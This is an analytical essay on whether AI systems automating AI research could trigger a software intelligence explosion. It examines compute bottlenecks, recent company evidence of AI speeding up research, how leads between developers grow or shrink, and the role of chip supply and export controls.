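Forethought's model assumes that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experimental compute is exactly 1, and this assumption almost determines the answer. The elasticity, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages and a company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2.

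When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps the pace of research however many AI researchers a company adds. When σ is exactly 1, scarce compute slows research but does not cap its pace.

Epoch AI has argued that a cap is likely. In American manufacturing, economists have estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, and Epoch thought that a similar value in AI research would make a software feedback loop fizzle out before software had become ten times more efficient. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out what such values would mean. If thinking and compute start with equal weight, the fastest possible pace is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's:

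| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no ceiling |

Estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, and small differences within that range matter a great deal. At 0.71, the ceiling is below Forethought's median for the initial speed-up, so the loop would hit it immediately, whereas at 0.87 a developer could make a lot of progress before the ceiling had a noticeable effect.

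Forethought expects a higher value in AI research than in factories for several reasons. The manufacturing studies typically compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two, while a software feedback loop would multiply cognitive labour by thousands. The studies also look at the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that a company would progress about six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. AI researchers also often try an idea on a small model first, whereas a washing-machine factory can't test a new production line at a thousandth of the size.

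Forethought also argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of possible experiments, which sceptics take to be fixed, would therefore grow as AI improved its own software. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that efficiency gains don't allow more of those, because the largest runs benefit from the same gains. Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, making such experiments much rarer, yet algorithms kept improving.

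This reply shows that a shortage of near-frontier experiments hasn't stopped progress so far. But companies were adding researchers and total compute throughout that decade, so it is weak evidence about progress with a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's objection to extrapolating from factories also leaves a low ceiling possible, if nobody has observed a thousandfold increase in thinking with fixed equipment.

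Forethought thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. A shortage of compute would then have little effect on the early stages of the loop but might well stop it later. Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that a developer could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year and without new hardware.

### Evidence from four companies

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI developers. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

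Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to changing prices. Researchers' wages rose over the period while the price of a given amount of computation fell steeply. A company that can replace researchers with compute should respond by using much more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. Whitfill and Wu compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices, and the strength of the relationship gives σ.

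They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured compute as raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments at that scale.

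The results diverge because a day's wages bought a researcher far more calculations in 2024 than in 2014, but the largest models had grown so much that a single full-scale test cost more relative to wages. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers need more calculations or full-scale tests of the largest models.

Whitfill and Wu use "explosion" to mean that algorithms improve at an ever-increasing rate with fixed compute. The condition for an explosion also depends on σ. They use φ for the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones. Each percentage improvement makes the next one easier to find when φ is above 1 and harder when φ is below 1. As before, λ is the penalty for working in parallel, and γ is the weight of compute in research.

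- If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, it requires φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, which is Forethought's condition that r exceeds 1, in different symbols.
- If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1.

An explosion is plausible if the estimate of 2.58 is right, since earlier research found that φ + λ could be above 1, but very unlikely if the estimate near zero is right, because φ alone would then have to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since it would mean that even a constant team of human researchers with constant compute would improve algorithms ever faster. Even without an explosion, research could become many times faster before reaching its ceiling if σ were just below 1, which might be enough to decide who is first.

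The data don't show which specification is right. The weakest figures are those for research compute, which companies don't publish. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption weakens the frontier-experiment estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-scale experiments a company can run never changes, so the regression has to measure the response to an input that is constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

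The raw-compute estimate rests on better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation lowered it from 2.58 to roughly zero. If raw compute were the right measure, the estimate should have stayed about the same.

### More capable systems and cheaper ones

Forethought's analysis starts from full automation, which no developer has reached. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the research institute GovAI, models the earlier stage, in which AI performs some research tasks and humans perform the rest. Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given number of chips.

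With fixed chips and staff, the self-improvement loop requires AI both to use less computing power per task and to take on new tasks. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If AI takes on more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the developer has to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, much like Forethought's r, and the loop sustains itself only if both returns exceed 1.

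His figure for efficiency is barely above that line. AI has recently become about 2.5 times more efficient each year, while research staff at frontier developers have grown about 2.4 times a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. His figure for capability is 3.45. He bases it on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs a human.

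All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that the data are too poor to treat 49% as the probability of a self-sustaining loop. He is more confident that efficiency is a more likely obstacle than capability.

The disagreement over efficiency is central to whether software can advance without more chips. Tadepalli's pooled estimates include one by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from innovations that help more as models get larger, leaving an improvement of about 2.6 times over eleven years. Much of the apparent progress in software may therefore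 have depended on developers having more compute. If Tadepalli used only that estimate, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1, and a self-improvement loop on fixed chips would die out almost immediately. Other estimates, including one based on the falling price of running models, are more than ten times as high.

Tadepalli also leaves experimental compute out of his model, which he regards as a critical omission. The chips in the model only run AI researchers, and those researchers never wait for a test to finish. The model also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a gain in efficiency, which may make the loop look weaker than it would be. His 49% is close to Forethought's 60%, but this is weak confirmation because neither calculation tests whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop.

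### How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The direct test would be to hold a frontier developer's computing power fixed and see whether its AI systems kept making faster progress. No company has published a test like this. Their publications since the spring of 2026 show how much AI contributes while computing power continues to grow.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is the most detailed account a developer has given of automating its own work. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI.

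Claude was weaker at deciding what to do. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models to suggest the next step from the same starting point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

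Inferring faster AI progress from more code takes several uncertain steps. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that eight times as much code of unchanged quality implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress, while a model by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project suggests about eight times. Anthropic thought doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. The more a company depends on experiments that take time and chips, the less it benefits from faster researchers, so these estimates differ partly because of disagreement about how much compute matters. The polls don't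 settle the matter. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that such a survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

METR then spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster and so could not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

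This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research at a frontier developer. If software used to supply half of all progress, as Forethought assumes, then doubling the total without faster growth in compute means that software now improves about three times as fast. But METR found only that compute growth had not sped up, so compute may still have grown a great deal. The finding also covers only training compute, and Anthropic may have devoted many more chips to experiments or to running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The study therefore separates the effect of better software from that of an unusual increase in training compute, but it can't show what would have happened with no increase in chips.

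Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, co-founder Sam McCandlish explains that the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown others how to go faster. METR noted that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

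Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google credited greater compute and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Things may have changed between the two statements, but the October report, unlike the interview remark, had figures behind it and at least tried to distinguish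 the effects of compute from those of automation.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these and similar data that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than standard tests suggest, and that its progress on them is falling further behind well-known forecasts. If Naam is right, Tadepalli's estimate for capability, which uses the standard tests, is probably too high.

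OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. This rare attempt to value AI labour in compute suggests that each can partly replace the other. But the choice was hypothetical, and a researcher who would give up 30% might refuse to give up 90%. The agents also use compute. At list prices, the median researcher's agent use cost $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September.

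OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its models' pretraining loss on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text on average. OpenAI published the report to argue for shared limits on development. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and recent models have gone below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

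More compute and better algorithms both reduce pretraining loss, so the curve does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The curve's steepness may also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into units after GPT-4, which could distort comparisons with older models. He also points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure.

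In a small test that accounted for the cost of compute, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the NanoGPT contest from a record set in March 2026, according to The Decoder. Humans had been spending about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. On fixed hardware, AI was slightly useful and often more expensive than people. However, the contest was already so optimised that few easy gains remained, and developers have since released considerably stronger models. Repeating the test with Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would be more informative about the self-improvement loop than another poll of employees.

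The AI Futures Project wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. All the contributors to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one developer. The update contains no new measurements, so it isn't evidence of whether the speed-up would continue if chip supplies halted. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, so even forecasters who expect very rapid self-improvement think people could delay it.

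## What happens to a lead when AI does the research

If AI is starting to speed up research at the leading developers, a small lead could become a large one. How large depends on whether the lead is measured as a time lead, the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, or as a capability gap, how much better the leader's system is than the follower's at a given moment. People often treat the two as the same thing because they rise and fall together when progress is steady, but automated research can multiply the capability gap without changing the time lead.

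### How three months becomes a 256-fold gap

Suppose two developers have the same chips, one is three months behind the other, and software doubles every three months, as Forethought assumes it has done recently. A doubling is any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The leader is one doubling ahead, so the capability gap is 2×.

Now the leader automates its research, and its software improves eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median estimate of the speedup. A doubling now takes about eleven days. The follower automates its own research three months later, and by then the leader has made eight doublings, so its software is 256 times as good as the follower's. Those eight doublings would have taken two years at the old pace. But the follower now improves at the new pace too and can make them in three months, so the leader is still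 three months ahead.

What happens next depends on r, the returns parameter in Forethought's model: progress speeds up if it is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Holding r fixed and using Forethought's median for the other parameter, the gap develops like this:

| Returns to research (r) | Gap when the follower automates | Gap three months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 110× | about 30× |
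| 1 | 256× | 256× |
| 1.2 | about 600× | more than 10,000× |

The time lead is three months throughout, because the follower repeats the leader's path three months late.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which any gap grows ever faster once AI does the research, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. In the table, the gap behaves this way only in the last row. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches its limits, so a leader that started in the last row would eventually move to the first. If both developers reached the same limit, the gap would disappear, but that would help the follower little if the leader had crossed the capability threshold long before.

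Training a new frontier model takes about three months, so developers could produce a better one every eleven days only by shortening training or improving models after it. Forethought tested a version of its model in which developers use some of their software improvements to shorten training instead of making models more capable. Each time the pace of research doubles, one doubling of software goes to halving the training time. The results hardly changed. Developers can also improve a finished model through further post-training, which takes much less time. New models would still arrive in jumps, and the gap between the models actually in use could be well below 256× for part of the time.

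### When a follower overtakes

So far the two developers have had equal compute. If the follower had ten times as much, it could run more AI researchers and experiments, but it would not be ten times as productive. The economist Li Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the chips only double the pace (Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*). Under that assumption, ten times the chips would make the follower about 3.2 times as fast.

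Suppose the leader needs T months to get from automated research to the capability threshold. The follower starts three months later and needs T/3.16 months, so it crosses first if

T > 3 / (1 − 1/3.16), or about 4.4 months.

If doubling times stay constant, the leader makes 11.7 doublings in 4.4 months. The follower therefore wins if the threshold lies more than about 12 doublings beyond the automation of research, where software is more than 3,000 times as good as it was when research was automated. If r is 1.2, the leader makes more doublings in that time, and the 12 rises to about 15. If r is 0.8, it falls to about 9.

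Whether the follower can win depends heavily on how much more compute it has than the leader. With only twice the leader's compute, it can win only if the race lasts more than ten months, or 27 doublings. No amount of compute helps if the leader crosses the threshold within three months, because the follower hasn't automated its research by then.

Nobody knows how many doublings separate automated research from the threshold. Gan borrows a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Coding is only part of research, so full automation of research would come within those 18 months. If at least six months remained after that, the follower with ten times the compute would have time to win.

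The calculation assumes that each developer's compute stays fixed, that both divide it in the same way, and that neither learns anything from the other. It also gives the follower ten times the leader's chips. A developer with that many chips would not normally be behind, but a government that pooled the chips of several lagging companies might be.

The calculation also understates the follower's chances because it counts only software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capability as depending on the efficiency of the training methods multiplied by the training compute. On that view, a follower using ten times the leader's compute could match the leader's model with methods a tenth as efficient. The larger training run may also make the follower's methods work better if much of the past gain in efficiency depended on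 scale, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests.

### Followers that copy

Most followers have less compute than the leader, and they keep up partly by copying. Gan models a follower of this kind. Its own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, a, while ideas spreading from the leader close a fixed share of the remaining gap, δ. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in

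ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where u is the ratio of copied progress to its own research at the moment the leader stops. Copying is fast while the gap is wide and slows as it narrows, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own work.

In Gan's main example, which also lets compute grow, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If it had the leader's compute and copied nothing, it would need only 4.4 months (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). The leader took six months to make the same progress because it had fewer chips then than it has now.

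A follower can't overtake the leader by copying, because once they are level there is nothing left to copy. In Gan's model, the follower overtakes only if its own research is faster than the leader's. In the example, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed, which the leader reaches by giving 50% of its compute to capability research. The leader can therefore stay ahead by giving as little as 0.9%, but with 0.5% it loses the lead after about 20 months.

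Gan derived the 81% from the AI Futures Project's guesses, not measurements, of how far behind the follower is and how long it would take to catch up. But the reasoning about overtaking does not depend on the exact share. A follower that relies on copying can stay close to the leader for years, but it needs chips and researchers of its own to overtake it.

The companies' recent record is a partial test of whether a lead keeps growing. In early 2026 Anthropic had an especially strong lead in coding agents, the tools that do most to speed up AI research. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that OpenAI always stayed close enough to catch up, and that by the middle of the year people widely considered its GPT-5.5 as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.7. If a lead in such tools reinforced itself, Anthropic should have pulled further ahead.

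This may only show that the feedback was still too weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on Epoch's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the figure at roughly 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising. We can infer little from competition at 9% about how competition would go at 20%.

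### Building the next model with the leader's model

A follower might not have to copy the leader's methods, because it could use the leader's AI to do its own research. Suppose the leader uses each model to develop the next, and puts the third one on sale. A follower can rent the third model and use it to develop its own fourth. The follower avoids the cost of developing the first two, and may finish the fourth before the leader does if it has more compute. If this works, self-improvement doesn't protect a lead, since rivals can use every model the leader sells for their own research.

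The argument overlooks that renting a model gives the follower the model's labour but not the methods used to train it. The follower's rented researchers are as good as the leader's, but they start with training methods that are months older and have to rediscover what the leader already knows. With more chips, they might do so quickly.

The leader could forbid customers to use its model for developing competing AI. That rule would be hard to enforce, because AI research looks much like other programming. Limiting how much each customer can buy is more practical. The median OpenAI researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day. At that rate, a rival with a thousand researchers would spend almost $900 million a year. A customer of that size is easy to notice, unless it spreads its purchases over many accounts.

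The most effective response is for the leader to keep its best model off the market. It could use that model internally and sell weaker general models, capable but narrow ones, or products the AI has made. Developers already do some of this, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon. When progress is fast, delaying the sale is enough to preserve much of the gap. In the 256-fold example, a model that goes on sale three months after the leader starts using it is eight doublings out of date.

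Internal use also frees up chips, because hardware that would serve customers can run AI researchers instead. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. When AI researchers are productive enough, a developer may earn more in the long run by using its chips to develop the next model than by renting them out.

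But a leader that holds back its best model gives up revenue it could spend on chips. A rival that sells its best model can use the income to build the compute advantage it needs to overtake. The leader also loses what it would have learned from how customers used the model. How much the lost revenue hurts depends on investors. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, rather than sales, funds most of AI developers' spending, so a company whose investors believed in its unreleased model could hold it back for some time, and the length of its lead would then depend on them.

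A model kept internal can still be stolen. Anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the leader's permission or limits. Theft removes the whole capability gap at once, which no amount of rented access does. If AI improves faster at breaking into computers than at defending them, theft will get easier just as the leader's weights become most valuable.

Stolen weights go out of date, though. In the same example, a thief that needs a month to get the model running is already behind again by about a factor of six. From then on the contest depends on compute, and a thief with fewer chips than its victim will keep falling further behind unless it steals again. Theft helps most when the thief has plenty of chips and lacks only the methods.

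### RAND's model of lasting economic advantage

A lead can also grow through money, without AI improving itself. Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead turns into lasting economic dominance in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND that leaves open the separate question of military dominance. Sytsma models a leading economic bloc and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI technology is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it.

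Left alone, each gap tends to shrink as the follower imitates and invests, but the gaps also feed one another. Wide use produces experience that improves the technology (a link of strength β), better technology spreads more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). Write λ for the rate at which a gap grows by itself, so that a negative λ means it shrinks. A λ of −0.14 for technology, for example, halves the gap in about five years. With a subscript for technology (T), use (U) or hardware (H), the lead keeps growing in any of three cases:

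- *Intelligence explosion:* λ_T is above zero, so better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.
- *Development flywheel:* β × ρ is greater than λ_T × λ_U, so use and quality reinforce each other faster than imitation erodes them. This applies while hardware is plentiful.
- *Hardware moat:* β × μ is greater than λ_T × (λ_H + μ), so the leader turns its income into hardware, and the hardware into better AI, faster than the follower can respond. This applies when hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly.

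Under the flywheel condition, the lead grows if the product of β and ρ is greater than the product of the λs for technology and use. Otherwise the lead fades. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though the follower imitates at the same speed in both cases.

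Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. The lead faded in 20–24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years hardly affected how often the lead faded, but it made the hundredfold gap more common. Of the runs that reached that gap, 96% involved an intelligence explosion. Eighty runs reached it through the hardware moat and only two through the flywheel.

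These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λ_T uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, which means about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion. He let β and ρ take any value from 0 to 1, and says there is no evidence to narrow this down. The conditions for divergence are more useful than the percentages, since researchers could in principle measure how fast followers imitate and how much developers learn from wide use.

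The model also gives a rough estimate of how long outsiders have to act. In Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to reach the hundredfold gap was about 10 years through an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years through the other routes. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years. Sytsma then let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and slow the leader's research once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest version of this policy prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. When the follower acted earlier, the 12% rose to about 25%.

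The model starts once AI can do any work that humans do, and it measures income, so it can't show who crosses the capability threshold first. It also leaves out alliances and third countries, and Sytsma does not claim that dominance must be permanent. But the hardware advantage also matters before the threshold, because a developer that sells useful AI and spends the proceeds on chips can widen its lead even if everyone knows its methods.

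### Software, chip design and chip production

The leader in RAND's analysis buys its hardware. AI could also help design chips and eventually make them, which would bring other companies and countries into the race. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. The first is the software loop. In the second, AI takes over research at chip companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the third, AI and robots build and run the chip factories, and even mine the raw materials.

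| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of today's AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | Also the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
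| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | Also countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states |

Forethought calls its numbers very rough, and they exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. The higher figures for hardware are based partly on history, since each doubling of research effort in computer hardware has produced roughly five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. The argument for production is simpler, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, provided the raw materials don't run short.

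Forethought expects the loops to start in the order the table lists them. Software comes first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe all of it themselves. Chip research relies more on knowledge that specialists pass on to their apprentices, and its experiments need physical equipment. Production needs capable robots, which have been slow to develop.

If the software loop alone is enough to reach the threshold, the contest is among the few companies that already have large stocks of chips, and one of them might pull far ahead. A country that began building chip factories then would finish years too late. If the loop stalls short of the threshold, the leader has to wait for better chips or more of them, and it depends on suppliers who can choose whom to serve. Meanwhile, its followers can catch up on software.

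In one of Forethought's scenarios, the software loop slows after roughly a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings. In the earlier example, with constant doubling times, the leader reaches that point less than four months after automating its research. A follower with equal compute reaches it three months later, which closes the 256-fold gap. The follower with ten times the compute reaches it about two weeks after the leader. Progress then depends mainly on chips, and that follower has ten times as many as the leader.

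## Computing power and controls on its supply

A developer that is behind can overtake the leader if it has far more chips, so an institution that decides who gets chips may be able to change which developer reaches superhuman AI first. Chips are also much easier to withhold than ideas. An engineer who changes jobs can take a training method abroad from memory, but chips have to be shipped, the best ones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and only a handful of companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Outsiders can also estimate the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, a model that Nvidia launched in 2022.

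### How much of a lead comes from compute

The developers with the most compute might lead because of it, or because they also have the best methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression splits each score into four parts:

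- the effect of training compute
- the effect of the release date, which stands for methods that the whole field shares
- the effect of the developer, which stands for methods that one company keeps to itself (the "secret sauce")
- a remainder peculiar to the model

If the other parts stay the same, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%.

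Compute accounts for most of the performance of frontier models. Mertens and colleagues compare the highest-scoring models of their first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, and training compute rose about 5,000-fold. Over the same time, progress shared by the whole field improved performance only as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. The researchers attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they round to 80–90%. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

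The 5,000-fold figure exaggerates how fast frontier compute grew, because Llama 2 wasn't really at the frontier when it came out in July 2023, four months after OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, which would be roughly tenfold over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, from the website LifeArchitect.ai. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without that site's estimates, compute was still the main driver, but this also removed large proprietary models, which matter most here.

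The study's results show a smaller role for compute among large models. Among the larger half of the major developers' models (61 models), ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.6 instead of 2.2. Applied to this group, the study's formula equates shared progress with about a 50-fold increase in compute, rather than 7.5-fold. These models are the closest to the contest for first place, though the margins of error are wide.

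Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in efficiency between models from the same company. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics test the difference was 186-fold. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips could more than make up for the shortage if it could reliably build its most efficient kind of model, but nobody has shown that a company can do this. The 41-fold spread reflects real differences in method, but also luck, specialised models and probably errors in the compute figures. Nvidia and Microsoft were the most efficient companies, using compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, yet the top models in the first and last periods came from Meta and OpenAI.

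The study gives good evidence that leading models use a great deal of compute, but weaker evidence that taking compute away from a developer would make it lose the lead. A rich company buys more chips, but it also hires better researchers and pays for better data, and a company with a good model attracts money for more chips. Because nobody assigned the chips at random, a regression can't fully separate these causes. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding them reduced the estimated contribution of training compute to frontier progress, though compute remained the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become the norm, and post-training, which the study mostly left out, uses far more compute than it did then.

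### Inventing, copying and distilling

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can keep up. This is a realistic handicap, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu did together. Such a developer could invent better methods, copy the leader's, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Each approach closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because if both become twice as efficient, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage in compute.

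A shortage of compute gives followers a reason to look for efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But leaders can run more experiments, and some innovations, including the transformer, save more compute as models grow. Leaders also pay better, with OpenAI and Anthropic paying early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch thinks leaders are more likely to out-invent followers than the reverse.

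Copying works to some extent. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several developers released their own within months. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that one of these models, DeepSeek-R1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need about three months to train a model with it, and the leader would be advancing during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do research. The leaders copy too, and Chinese developers make this easy by publishing their methods.

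Epoch found that the strongest reason to think followers can keep up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is often legitimate, and many companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about developers who distil a rival's model without permission.

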